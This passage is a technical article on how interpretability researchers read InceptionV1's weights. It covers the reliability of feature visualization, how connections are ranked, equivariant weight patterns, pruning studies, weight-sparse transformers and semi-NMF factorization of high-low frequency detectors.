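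The study recruited 323 people online and compared five conditions with 50 participants each. Participants were right in 60% of trials without reference images, 67% with feature visualizations, and between 66% and 67% with the other kinds of reference image. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants. Simple rules that used no reference images, such as choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden, were right in 63% of trials.

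These results don't support the idea that optimized images are better than photographs at revealing causes. But the test was fairly coarse. A large square can hide several features at once, and accuracy varied a lot from neuron to neuron. The sample came only from the 3×3 and max-pooling branches, so it did not include the curve detectors of mixed3b, which are all in the 5×5 branch. Neither study asked people to read a kernel map with the pictures attached.

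### Pictures that do not match the neuron's behavior

A picture may also be entirely wrong about what a neuron does on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a few units to InceptionV1, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from images produced by feature visualization. The modified output neurons responded to photographs almost exactly as before, but their feature visualizations could show anything the researchers chose, such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made the pictures of all 512 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, look nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

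Later work has made such manipulation more effective. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a method that made the picture of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output look more like a Dalmatian. The method preserved the network's accuracy better than ProxPulse, an existing method for the same purpose.

There is no reason to suspect that anyone tampered with the InceptionV1 that the circuits team studied. The manipulations show what is possible, and they matter most when whoever supplies a network has an interest in hiding what it does. *Don't trust your eyes* also reports that ordinary networks process feature visualizations along largely different paths from photographs, using the similarity between two photographs of the same category as the standard. This result is more troubling for interpreting an ordinary network, because if a picture for the category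 "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same intermediate neurons as photographs of cats do.

This finding matters especially for weight diagrams, which explain a neuron by the earlier neurons that feed it. If the picture activates a neuron through one set of earlier neurons and photographs activate it through another, a label based on the picture can lead a reader to emphasize the wrong connections. It is less clear how often this happens in the early layers, because the argument begins with neurons in the last layer, which stand for object categories. Many more operations separate those neurons from the image than separate a curve detector from it.

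Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization can be guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. You have to know a good deal about a network before you can be certain that its pictures are right, so confidence in a label has to come from other evidence. The proof does not imply that a given picture is wrong, and Geirhos and colleagues still regard the pictures as a useful tool.

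### Dataset examples and synthetic images

The circuits project was already collecting such evidence before these studies appeared. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves, including one from feature visualization. Two others also concern how the neurons respond to images, and address different weaknesses of the optimized pictures.

Dataset examples are ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron, and they show how it behaves on the kind of image the network normally receives. Photographs that strongly activate a curve detector reliably show curves in the expected orientation, while those that activate it moderately tend to show less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. An optimized image shows only the extreme, so it is important to look at moderate activations too. Photographs can also reveal a second, unrelated kind of image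 that activates the neuron, which a single optimized image may miss. They would also expose the tampering with InceptionV1, because the modified neurons still respond to their original categories in photographs.

Synthetic images deal with the problem that features occur together in photographs. The circuits team drew curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds and measured how curve detectors responded. The detectors fired only near the expected orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Because the researchers controlled what changed between images, they could attribute changes in activation to the curve itself. Suitable images are harder to make for neurons that detect complicated objects, but Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to draw a dog's head from different angles.

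The remaining arguments use the weights themselves and rotated photographs, which are used to measure each neuron's tuning curve. Interpreting the weights requires knowing what the earlier neurons detect, so mislabeling a neuron in one layer could lead to misreading neurons in the next. Dataset examples and synthetic images avoid this problem because they test each neuron directly.

Adding photographs to the optimized pictures does not necessarily help people predict a neuron's behavior. In one of the occlusion study's five conditions, participants saw five photographs and four feature visualizations together, and they did about as well as with either kind alone. But they saw the nine images for a few seconds, while the circuits team examined some neurons at length and could test its guesses with new images. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues conclude only that any other kinds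 of images that make them fire must be rare or activate them weakly.

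## Which connections were shown, and how were they arranged?

A mixed3b neuron in the 5×5 branch has 256 kernel maps, one for each neuron in mixed3a, and a diagram has room for only a few of them. The circuits team usually drew the maps with the largest weights. To find these, the team had to reduce each map to a single number.

### Ranking by size

The team used the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

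norm(i, j) = √(Σ W[x, y, i, j]²)

The sum covers every cell of the map. Squaring removes the signs, so an inhibitory connection counts as much as an excitatory one. The norm also limits the connection's effect: if the squares of the earlier neuron's activations in the window add up to 1, that neuron cannot raise or lower the later neuron's input by more than the norm.

Four invented examples show which kinds of maps this ranking places higher. The first is the arc map used earlier, with five cells set to 1 and twenty set to −0.2.

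| Map | Contribution if the earlier neuron fires everywhere at strength 1 | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Arc | 1 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 in the two left columns, −0.5 in the two right columns, 0 between | 0 | 2.24 |
| A single cell of 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 in every cell | 10 | 2 |

Ranking by L2 norm keeps maps like the left-right one near the top. Ranking by the plain sum of the weights would put that map last because its two halves cancel, even though the earlier neuron contributes 5 if it fires only in the two left columns. Maps of this shape are common among the high-low frequency detectors. The L2 norm is also higher when the weights are concentrated in a few cells, so the single-cell map comes first and the uniform map last, although the uniform map contributes four times as much when the earlier neuron fires everywhere.

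The team drew a handful of the strongest inputs for the early-layer circuits it discussed. Readers could click on a neuron's picture to see its weight maps for the 50 strongest connections from the previous layer and the 50 strongest to the next. The team offered this so that anyone worried about cherry-picking could check whether a diagram had left out a strong input that didn't fit the explanation.

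The list is only a partial safeguard, since for a neuron in mixed3b it omits 206 of the 256 inputs. It also cannot correct for the choice of which neurons to write about, a question that *Visualizing Weights* deliberately sets aside. The rankings of outputs are less reliable than those of inputs because all the inputs to a neuron have the same number of weights per connection, while its outputs may go to a branch with one weight per connection or to a branch with 25.

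### Small multiples

The team drew the maps for the chosen inputs side by side in the same format, each with a picture of its earlier neuron. Designers call this arrangement small multiples. *Visualizing Weights* gives the curve detector mixed3b 342 as an example. Every panel covers the same window, so a reader can compare where the different inputs excite the neuron and where they inhibit it.

Panels showing the connections between two families of neurons can form a grid, with one family along each axis. A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect variations of the same feature, such as a curve in different orientations. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows such a grid for four early curve detectors and four later ones, with a quarter turn between neighbors. The following table is a simplified version that names each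 detector by the direction in which its curve bulges.

| | Early, up | Early, right | Early, down | Early, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later, up | excites | | inhibits | |
| Later, right | | excites | | inhibits |
| Later, down | inhibits | | excites | |
| Later, left | | inhibits | | excites |

The excitatory panels lie on the diagonal, where the two orientations match. The blank cells stand for pairs a quarter turn apart. Olah and colleagues describe the panels off the diagonal as generally inhibitory. They found the full grid hard to understand, so they redrew the matching and opposite pairs separately.

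The diagonal is visible only because both axes are sorted by orientation. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so a grid sorted by number would usually scatter the excitatory panels. The team could determine each neuron's orientation from its picture or from rotated photographs, without looking at the weights in the grid, so the sorting does not create the pattern. A grid sorted by its weights would be weaker evidence, because that kind of sorting can make random numbers look orderly.

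### Weights that rotate

The pattern inside the panels also rotates. Suppose the invented arc map connects the two detectors for upward-bulging curves. Its five positive cells are at (−2, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). Because y increases downward, a clockwise quarter turn moves the cell at (x, y) to (−y, x). The positive cells move to (0, −2), (1, −1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), forming an arc that bulges to the right. One would expect this map between the two detectors for right-bulging curves, and the real maps rotate the same way.

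The general rule is

W[R(x, y), T(i), T(j)] = W[x, y, i, j]

Here R rotates the offset, and T replaces a neuron with the member of its family that detects the rotated feature. Rotating the two neurons and the positions in the window together leaves the weight unchanged.

Olah and colleagues call this property equivariance, after a mathematical term for functions that satisfy

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

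For the curve detectors, x is the image around some position, and f(x) is the list of activations there of the family's ten rotated copies. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image, and on the right side it moves each activation to the neuron for the rotated curve. If the family is equivariant, both sides give the same list. The curve detectors are only approximately equivariant, and some other families lack a neuron for one of the orientations.

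Equivariance reduces the work of reading a grid. If two families have ten orientations each, there are 100 maps between them. If each map, apart from its rotation, depends only on the difference between the two orientations, ten maps are enough to work out the rest. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied throughout a program, which a reader needs to understand only once.

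A 5×5 grid lines up with itself only after quarter turns. Ten evenly spaced orientations would be 36 degrees apart, and a 36-degree turn leaves most cells between grid positions, so the weights in a full family can only approximate a rotated pattern.

Connections between color center-surround neurons, which respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it, are similarly regular. In a grid of these neurons from two successive layers, sorted by hue, each earlier neuron excites the later neuron with the same hue and inhibits those with slightly different hues. The weights in this grid are close to zero when the hues are far apart. In earlier layers, neurons also inhibit those with very different hues, but later layers have already separated those hues, and the inhibition there is mostly between similar ones.

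### Combining directions into round shapes

In the circuits above, both the earlier and the later neurons come in several versions. In other circuits, a family of rotated neurons feeds a single neuron with no preferred direction. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* shows an example in which color-contrast detectors, which respond to green on one side and purple on the other, feed into center-surround neurons.

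The right edge of a green spot on a purple background has green on the left and purple on the right. A contrast detector that prefers this order should excite a center-surround neuron that responds to such a spot when the detector fires in the right half of the window. The colors are in the opposite order at the left edge, so the same detector should have negative weights there. A detector that prefers green above purple should be excitatory at the bottom of the window and inhibitory at the top, so the maps rotate with the orientation of the earlier neuron. For a neuron that responds to a purple spot on green, the signs should be reversed.

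The pattern also occurs with inputs and outputs swapped. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. The inputs that respond to fine detail have no preferred direction, and their weights rotate from one high-low frequency detector to the next. In a grid of small multiples, the weights would rotate along a row for one circuit and down a column for the other.

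Curve detectors combine into circle detectors in a similar way. The top of a circle bulges upward and its right side bulges to the right, so a circle detector needs excitation from the detector for upward-bulging curves at the top of its window and from the detector for right-bulging curves on the right. If each curve moves to the opposite side, so that the upward-bulging curve is at the bottom, the curves face away from the middle. The circuits team calls neurons that respond to this arrangement evolute detectors.

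The arrangement recurs at several scales. Curve detectors in conv2d2 help form a small circle detector in mixed3a. Curve detectors in mixed3a help form a medium-sized evolute detector in mixed3b, and curve detectors in mixed3b feed a large circle detector and a large evolute detector in mixed4a.

Neurons in layers before the curve detectors can combine edges in a similar way. One neuron detects small circles using edges at right angles to lines drawn from the center. Another responds to lines that spread outward, using edges that run along those lines. Both neurons take edges as input and differ only in how their weights are arranged.

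The connection from color-contrast detectors to line detectors involves hue and orientation, and Olah and colleagues arranged the contrast detectors roughly by both. A change of color from one side of a line to the other excites the line detector, whereas a change of color along the line inhibits it. This arrangement makes it easy to see that the sign of the weights changes with orientation and hardly at all with hue.

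### Left and right dog heads

In the middle layers, rotated families become less common and mirrored pairs more common, probably because photographs show dogs facing left and right but seldom upside down.

*Zoom In* traces a circuit that detects dog heads across four layers. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, then both excite neurons that respond to heads facing either way. The team calls this pattern "unioning over cases". Because the pathways inhibit each other, the circuit behaves somewhat like an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

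The kernel maps add information that a diagram of plain arrows would leave out. Some neurons in the circuit respond to a head with a neck, and their maps have excitation from the head detector only on the side where the head should be. For the mirrored neuron, this region is on the other side. If i and j are neurons in one pathway and M(i) and M(j) are their counterparts in the other, the symmetry is

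W[−x, y, M(i), M(j)] = W[x, y, i, j]

In the step that joins the pathways, the regions of excitation for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the center of the window in different directions. This lets the snouts meet at the same point, even though the rest of the head is on opposite sides of it.

As with the car detector, the arrangement of the weights is evidence against the simpler explanation that eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the window would be enough. Parts of heads also influence the final neurons more directly, outside the two pathways.

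A similar pair of neurons detects a human beside an animal, with the human on the left for one neuron and on the right for the other. Human detectors excite each neuron on the human's side of the window and inhibit it on the animal's side. The weights from other neurons, mostly dog detectors, have the opposite signs.

### Why would the weights be symmetric?

InceptionV1's design does not force its weights to be rotated or mirrored versions of one another. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that may explain part of the pattern. A network is equivariant to a transformation if applying it to the input changes the output in a matching way or leaves it unchanged. The theorem states that if such a network's parameters are identifiable, each of its layers must be equivariant too.

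A network's parameters are identifiable if any other parameters that compute the same function differ from them only by a rearrangement inside the layers. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. In some networks, one can also rescale a neuron's output and undo the change in the next layer. The theorem needs only a weaker condition, which ignores inactive and duplicate neurons.

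The proof works by absorbing a transformation into a network's weights. Suppose a classifier's scores do not change when the image is mirrored. Mirroring the first-layer filters has the same effect as mirroring the image, so the network with mirrored filters computes the same function as the original. By identifiability, the two sets of weights can differ only by a rearrangement of neurons. This rearrangement matches each neuron with its mirror image, and the weights in every layer must be consistent with it.

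The explanation fits the dog heads better than the curves. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows the same breed, which is a reason for an image classifier to give both versions the same scores. ImageNet provides less reason to treat a photograph and its rotated copy alike, although curves can appear at any angle in an upright photograph.

The theorem is also hard to apply to InceptionV1 because it assumes exact equivariance, while a trained classifier is at best approximately equivariant. In addition, InceptionV1 uses ReLUs, and the identifiability of deep ReLU networks is still an open problem. Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small images, with a penalty for treating mirrored images differently. With tanh, a smooth activation function, most first-layer filters were either symmetric or had a mirrored partner, in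 some cases with the signs reversed. With GELU, which resembles the ReLU, some filters formed pairs that bypassed the nonlinearity, especially in a network trained to reproduce its input.

### Examples chosen for clarity

The published grids show unusually tidy cases. Olah and colleagues say they picked the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, to make the circuit as simple as possible to teach. They also picked the center-surround neurons in the hue grid for their straightforward connections. Other color neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The article's picture of first-layer filters comes from a different version of InceptionV1, which has cleaner weights than the version the project studied.

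The grid is therefore good evidence that such a pattern exists, but weaker evidence of how regular a typical family is. *Zoom In* claims more broadly that every pair of early and later curve detectors with similar orientations has positive weights along the curve. Readers could check this in the lists of 50 connections. Olah and colleagues also warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which someone who reads only one map and rotates it would miss. They tried to build an equivariant network to check these readings.

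### The long tail of small weights

Choosing the largest weights leaves out many small ones. Even for the curve detectors, which Olah and colleagues studied most closely, *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. *Visualizing Weights* suggests that neurons that respond to several unrelated things may be a sign that the small weights do something important and subtle.

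Whether small weights matter depends on how they combine. Suppose each of the 206 inputs missing from a list of 50 changes a neuron's total input by 0.05. If all the changes are positive, they add up to 10.3, which outweighs five strong inputs contributing 1 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.7 in either direction. A diagram of only the strongest inputs cannot show which case applies.

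One way to test whether a few large weights account for a neuron's behavior is to remove the small ones and measure how much the behavior changes. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) did this for several image classifiers, including InceptionV1, in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. They asked what justified the choice of connections in the circuits project's diagram of a car detector, and how well those few connections preserved the neuron's activations.

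Their method gives every kernel a score, keeps those with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, without any further training. One of the scores was the average size of the kernel's weights, a measure close to the L2 norm. The others used gradients. The score that they adopted for their later experiments was

score = average of |a · ∂f/∂a|

where a is the kernel's own contribution at one position, f is the response of the neuron under study, and the average runs over all positions. A kernel scores highly if its contribution is large and the neuron is sensitive to it. Hamblin and colleagues added up the scores over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then measured the correlation between the neuron's activations before and after pruning.

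Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each network, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that could affect each neuron. In every network, including InceptionV1, choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the neurons' activations better than choosing them by weight size. This casts some doubt on choosing connections by size, but the circuits team had an easier task. Hamblin and colleagues pruned every layer back to the pixels, and a large weight two layers back may matter only to other neurons. That problem does not arise among a neuron's direct inputs, but ranking them by weight size can still go wrong because it ignores how strongly the earlier neurons fire.

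Most of Hamblin and colleagues' detailed results concern AlexNet. They fine-tuned one version to have many near-zero kernels. After they removed half of its kernels, each of the 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers still had activations that correlated above 0.99 with the originals. With heavier pruning, the results varied widely. For one neuron in the third layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to give highly correlated activations, and the strongest of these mainly detected a magenta dot. But when the researchers kept only 0.1% of the kernels in the fine-tuned network, about 81% of the pruned circuits no longer had a path from the image to the neuron.

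Many connections can therefore be unnecessary for a neuron's overall pattern of activation, though the number varies from neuron to neuron. The pruned connections may still have a role even when the correlation is high. Pruning can scale all the activations or shift them by a constant without changing the correlation, and 2,000 random photographs may contain few examples of rare responses, for which the small weights could still matter.

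The same paper also supports the idea that circle detectors combine curves, though again only for AlexNet. When Hamblin and colleagues pruned a detector of concentric circles to preserve its response to one arc, it still responded to arcs of other sizes in that orientation, but no longer to arcs in other orientations. The circuits for two differently oriented arcs shared less than 10% of their kernels.

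### Networks with fewer weights

Another approach is to build a smaller model. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) first made a large network that predicted the responses of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, and then looked for much smaller models that could do the same. The large model had 60 million parameters and the compact ones had about 10,000 each, according to ScienceBlog's news report on the study, *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain’s Visual Neurons Actually Work*.

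One compact model responded to small dots. The news report describes six components behind its size preference. Four detect corner-like curves at the edge of a dot, and two inhibit the response to long, continuous edges. A small dot activates all four excitatory components and causes little inhibition, while a large dot triggers the inhibition. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* also reports strong compression for two visual areas besides V4.

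None of this involves InceptionV1. The compact models learned to imitate a larger one, so they show that a few thousand weights can produce similar responses. The larger model may still compute its responses in a different way that depends partly on its small weights.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network used for language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They then looked for the smallest circuit in each model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

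Removing most of the model's weights made it easier to select which connections to show, but selection was still necessary. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to draw them all. Its four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used nine of them. Another circuit, which counted nested brackets, used six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could have traced that circuit without examples of the task.

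They checked the circuits in two ways. Holding every other node at its average value preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect test of whether a circuit reflects what the model really does. The title of a post cited in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) expresses the same concern, that such circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

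The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and their circuits may differ from those of an ordinary network. *Visualizing Weights* had called it speculative to draw conclusions about ordinary networks from sparse ones. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this by training a sparse model together with layers that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. They changed one channel in the sparse model so that it signaled a single quotation mark instead of a double one, and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

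## How does factorization reduce hundreds of input channels to a few?

Ranking a neuron's inputs keeps only a few channels. The circuits team also used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which keeps every channel but sorts them into groups with similar kernel maps, so a reader has only a few groups to interpret. Its main success was with the high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other.

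### Two smaller matrices

One-sided NMF starts by flattening the weight tensor into an ordinary matrix M, with a column for each input channel and a row for each combination of kernel position and output neuron:

M[(x, y, j), i] = W[x, y, i, j]

A column therefore holds all of one input channel's kernel maps, one after another. For six output neurons with a 3×3 window and 192 input channels, M has 54 rows and 192 columns, which makes 10,368 weights. The next step is to find two smaller matrices whose product comes close to M:

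M ≈ SC

With k factors, S has k columns and C has k rows. For a single weight, this means

W[x, y, i, j] ≈ Σ S[x, y, j, f] · C[f, i]

where the sum runs over the factors f. Row f of C is a channel factor. Its entries, called loadings, give each input channel's share in group f, and they must be zero or positive. Column f of S is a spatial factor, which contains one kernel map per output neuron and may have either sign. With two factors, S and C together contain 108 + 384 = 492 numbers.

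The constraint on C lets a reader interpret a spatial factor like any other kernel map. Substituting the approximation into the convolution gives

z(p, j) ≈ c(j) + Σ S[x, y, j, f] · h(p + (x, y), f)

h(q, f) = Σ C[f, i] · a(q, i)

Here h(q, f) is the combined activation of group f at position q. The loadings in C and the activations after a ReLU are never negative, so h is never negative, and a positive cell in the spatial factor can only raise the later neuron's input. If C had negative entries, h could be negative, and a positive cell would sometimes lower the input.

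Doubling a row of C and halving the matching column of S leaves the product unchanged. Loadings can therefore be compared within a factor, but a larger loading in one factor than in another may reflect only the choice of scale.

### Fitting the factors

The usual aim is to minimize the sum of squared differences between M and SC. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* states the sign constraint, but neither that article nor *Visualizing Weights* describes how the team fitted the matrices. The factorization was already known in statistics as semi-NMF, a name introduced in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008).

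Their algorithm improves S and C in turn. If C is fixed, the best S has a direct formula, the same as in ordinary least squares:

S = M Cᵀ (C Cᵀ)⁻¹

With S fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of C by a non-negative number that depends on the current error, so no entry can become negative. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that an entry that reaches zero under this rule stays at zero. They instead compute the best values for one row of C at a time and replace any negative ones with zero. Neither method increases the error in any round, and a few hundred rounds are usually enough.

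The procedure can settle on a poor solution if it starts in the wrong place, even if the error falls along the way. Gillis and Kumar proved that finding the best solution is NP-hard even with one factor, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

Ding and colleagues start from k-means clustering, which assigns each column of M to one group and represents the group by its average. This is the special case of one-sided NMF in which each channel has a loading of 1 in one factor and 0 in the others. If loadings can take other values, channels whose maps have the same shape but different strengths can share a group, and a channel can belong partly to several groups.

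Ordinary NMF requires S to be non-negative too, so it cannot reproduce negative entries and does not apply directly to weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) allows entries of any sign. It splits M into components, each a column multiplied by a row, and achieves the smallest possible squared error for any given number of components. The components must be at right angles to one another, which usually forces some of their entries to be negative.

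The restriction on C may reduce accuracy only slightly. Ding and colleagues compared semi-NMF with SVD on a 5×7 matrix of positive and negative numbers. With two factors, the error was 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.27940 for SVD. The semi-NMF loadings also separated the first three columns from the last four, as k-means did.

### One contrast, two factors

Consider an invented neuron with three inputs and a window of only two cells:

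| | High-frequency input A | High-frequency input B | Low-frequency input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Right | −2 | −1 | 3 |

The right row is the left row times −1, so the matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list. SVD needs only one component to reproduce it, the column (1, −1) multiplied by the row (2, 1, −3), up to scaling. This component mixes all three inputs, with positive loadings for the high-frequency ones and a negative loading for the low-frequency one.

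One-sided NMF cannot use that row because of the −3. No other single factor will do, because multiplying a non-negative row by one number cannot produce a row with both signs. Two factors reproduce the matrix exactly:

| Factor | Loading of A | Loading of B | Loading of low-frequency input | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Low-frequency | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

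For example, the left weight from the low-frequency input is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 3 = −3.

A theorem of Gillis and Kumar explains the extra factor. A matrix of rank r always has an exact one-sided factorization with either r or r + 1 factors. It needs only r if some linear combination of its rows is positive in every nonzero column. In the example, the only combinations are multiples of (2, 1, −3), and none of them is positive in all three columns.

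The weights contain one contrast, high frequency minus low frequency, which the sign constraint splits into two factors. Finding two factors is therefore not evidence that the neuron has two independent components. If the three columns belonged to detectors for a dog's ear, a blue patch and a diagonal line, the same numbers would give the same two factors with the same opposite maps. A researcher's discovery would have to be something else, such as the fact that all the inputs on one side of the split detect the same kind of thing.

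The theorem also makes a good fit weaker evidence that the inputs fall into natural groups, because one-sided NMF with k + 1 factors can always match the error of SVD with k components, even when there are no such groups.

The loadings are not unique. Adding 1 to every loading in the example gives (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 4). With the same spatial factors, the left row is still (3 − 1, 2 − 1, 1 − 4) = (2, 1, −3), because the additions cancel. Each group now contains all three inputs, but the error is the same, so it gives no reason to prefer the original, cleaner loadings.

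*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies semi-NMF to language model activations, and justifies this with Lee and Seung's 1999 result that non-negativity encourages descriptions built by adding parts. That result concerned ordinary NMF, where parts can't cancel each other. The argument is weaker when one of the two factors can have either sign, as these alternative loadings show.

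Splitting the matrix by sign removes the ambiguity in this example. R Documentation's *Transforming from Mixed-sign to Nonnegative Data* describes a function that separates a matrix into its positive and negative parts so that ordinary NMF can handle it. Stacking the two parts gives four non-negative rows, two of them (2, 1, 0) and two (0, 0, 3). Two non-negative factors can reproduce these rows exactly only if their loadings are multiples of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The loadings (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 4) fail because any sum of them includes some of every input. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions treating positive and negative influences separately, which may mean a split of this kind.

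### How many factors?

The person running the method chooses the number of factors, k. In the example, one factor can reproduce either the low-frequency column, leaving a squared error of 10 out of a total of 28, or the two high-frequency columns, leaving an error of 18. The starting point determines which of these solutions the alternating procedure finds. If S starts as (1, −1), the best non-negative C is (2, 1, 0). The best S for that C is again (1, −1), so the procedure stops at the worse solution. With two factors, the error can fall to zero.

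For real weights, the best possible error keeps shrinking as the number of factors, k, grows, until the fit is exact, so the error alone cannot determine which k to use. One can stop when another factor would improve the fit only slightly, or when the display cannot show any more, as in pictures that show three factors as red, green and blue. Changing k can also change the existing factors, because the method fits them all together, whereas the first component of SVD stays the same no matter how many components are computed.

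*Visualizing Weights* observes that very few components often explain much of the variance in the weights, though it does not give a rule. Sometimes the same few components work for a whole set of neurons. The paper's two main examples are the high-low frequency detectors and the neurons that distinguish black and white from color.

### An unexpected family of neurons

The circuits team found fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. Frequency here means how rapidly an image varies from place to place, so fine texture has high frequency and a blurred background has low frequency. Researchers had not expected to find these neurons, unlike curve detectors, which were already known from animal vision.

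Photographs that strongly activate mixed3a 136 often show a textured object, such as the lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head, in focus against a blurred background. The neuron also responds strongly to changes of frequency that are not at the edge of an object, such as the change from the brushed metal of an MP3 player to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.

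The team also made artificial images in which a fine pattern met a coarse one along a straight border, and varied the border's angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

A neuron could acquire such a preferred direction in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already have a direction, as the curve detectors of mixed3b do, or weight directionless texture detectors differently on opposite sides of its window. The weights support the second explanation. Most of the conv2d2 neurons with large weights to mixed3a 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse.

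Within each column of these maps, the weights roughly follow the ratio 1-2-1, with the middle cell about twice as strong as those above and below it. The same ratio appears in the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Center | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A Sobel filter applied to brightness measures how much brighter one side is than the other. The kernel maps similarly measure how much more texture one side has. The team mentions the resemblance only as a curiosity.

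Although the maps rotate from one detector to the next, the inputs divide into the same two groups each time. Neurons in one group respond to high-frequency textures in general, and those in the other to low-frequency ones.

### The high-frequency and low-frequency factors

To check whether the groups were real, the team applied one-sided NMF to the weights between conv2d2 and six of the fifteen detectors. It did the same for conv2d1, one layer further back, using expanded weights. The two factors in each case became the HF-factor and the LF-factor. These are the five largest loadings in each:

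| Earlier layer | Factor | Five largest loadings |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| conv2d2 | LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | HF | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| conv2d1 | LF | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

For conv2d2, the fifth loading is 59% of the first in the HF-factor and 77% in the LF-factor, so the leading low-frequency inputs have more similar loadings. The scale of a factor is arbitrary, so the higher numbers in the HF rows don't mean that high frequency matters more.

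A channel factor is a weighted combination of neurons, so the team could make a feature visualization of it. The visualizations showed a generic high-frequency pattern for the HF-factor and a low-frequency pattern for the LF-factor. Each factor might still have responded only to one particular texture, so the team measured tuning curves, which plot a response against a property of the image. Each test image contained a pattern of a single frequency, with a wavelength between a tenth of the image's width and its full width, and the team rotated the pattern. Rotation had little effect on either factor's response. Averaged over all angles, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones.

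The tuning curves matter more than the number of factors. The factorization used only weights, not information about what the conv2d2 neurons detect, so it did not require the members of a group to have similar preferences. Using six detectors also makes the grouping more convincing. A column of M contains an input's maps to all six, so two inputs fit well into the same factor only if their maps have similar shapes for every detector. The inputs to one detector divide almost automatically by the sign of their weights on the left, but the division could have differed across six detectors facing different ways.

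In the spatial factors, the LF-factor excites a detector where the detector expects low frequency and inhibits it where it expects high frequency. The HF-factor does the opposite, and the two sets of maps are very close to mirror images in sign. This resembles the rank-one example. If the spatial factors were exactly s and −s, and the channel factors were c₁ and c₂, the product would be

SC = s c₁ − s c₂ = s (c₁ − c₂)

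The near-symmetry suggests that the six detectors compute one contrast, high frequency minus low frequency, in six orientations. This contrast is a single component, which SVD could also have found. Describing it as two factors makes it easier to draw and test, since each factor has its own picture and tuning curve, but the second factor adds little information about where the weights are positive or negative.

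The HF-factor and some of its members, such as conv2d2 123, also respond slightly to bright greens and magentas. This may be why those are the only colors on the high-frequency side of the detectors' feature visualizations.

Another conv2d2 neuron, number 181, detects a contrast between textures and so has some spatial structure. If mixed3a 70 used that structure, the kernel map between them should have a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the map resembles those of the other high-frequency inputs, perhaps with a slight positive bias throughout. The team could check this only by looking at the individual kernel map instead of the factors.

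### Did the bottleneck create the factors?

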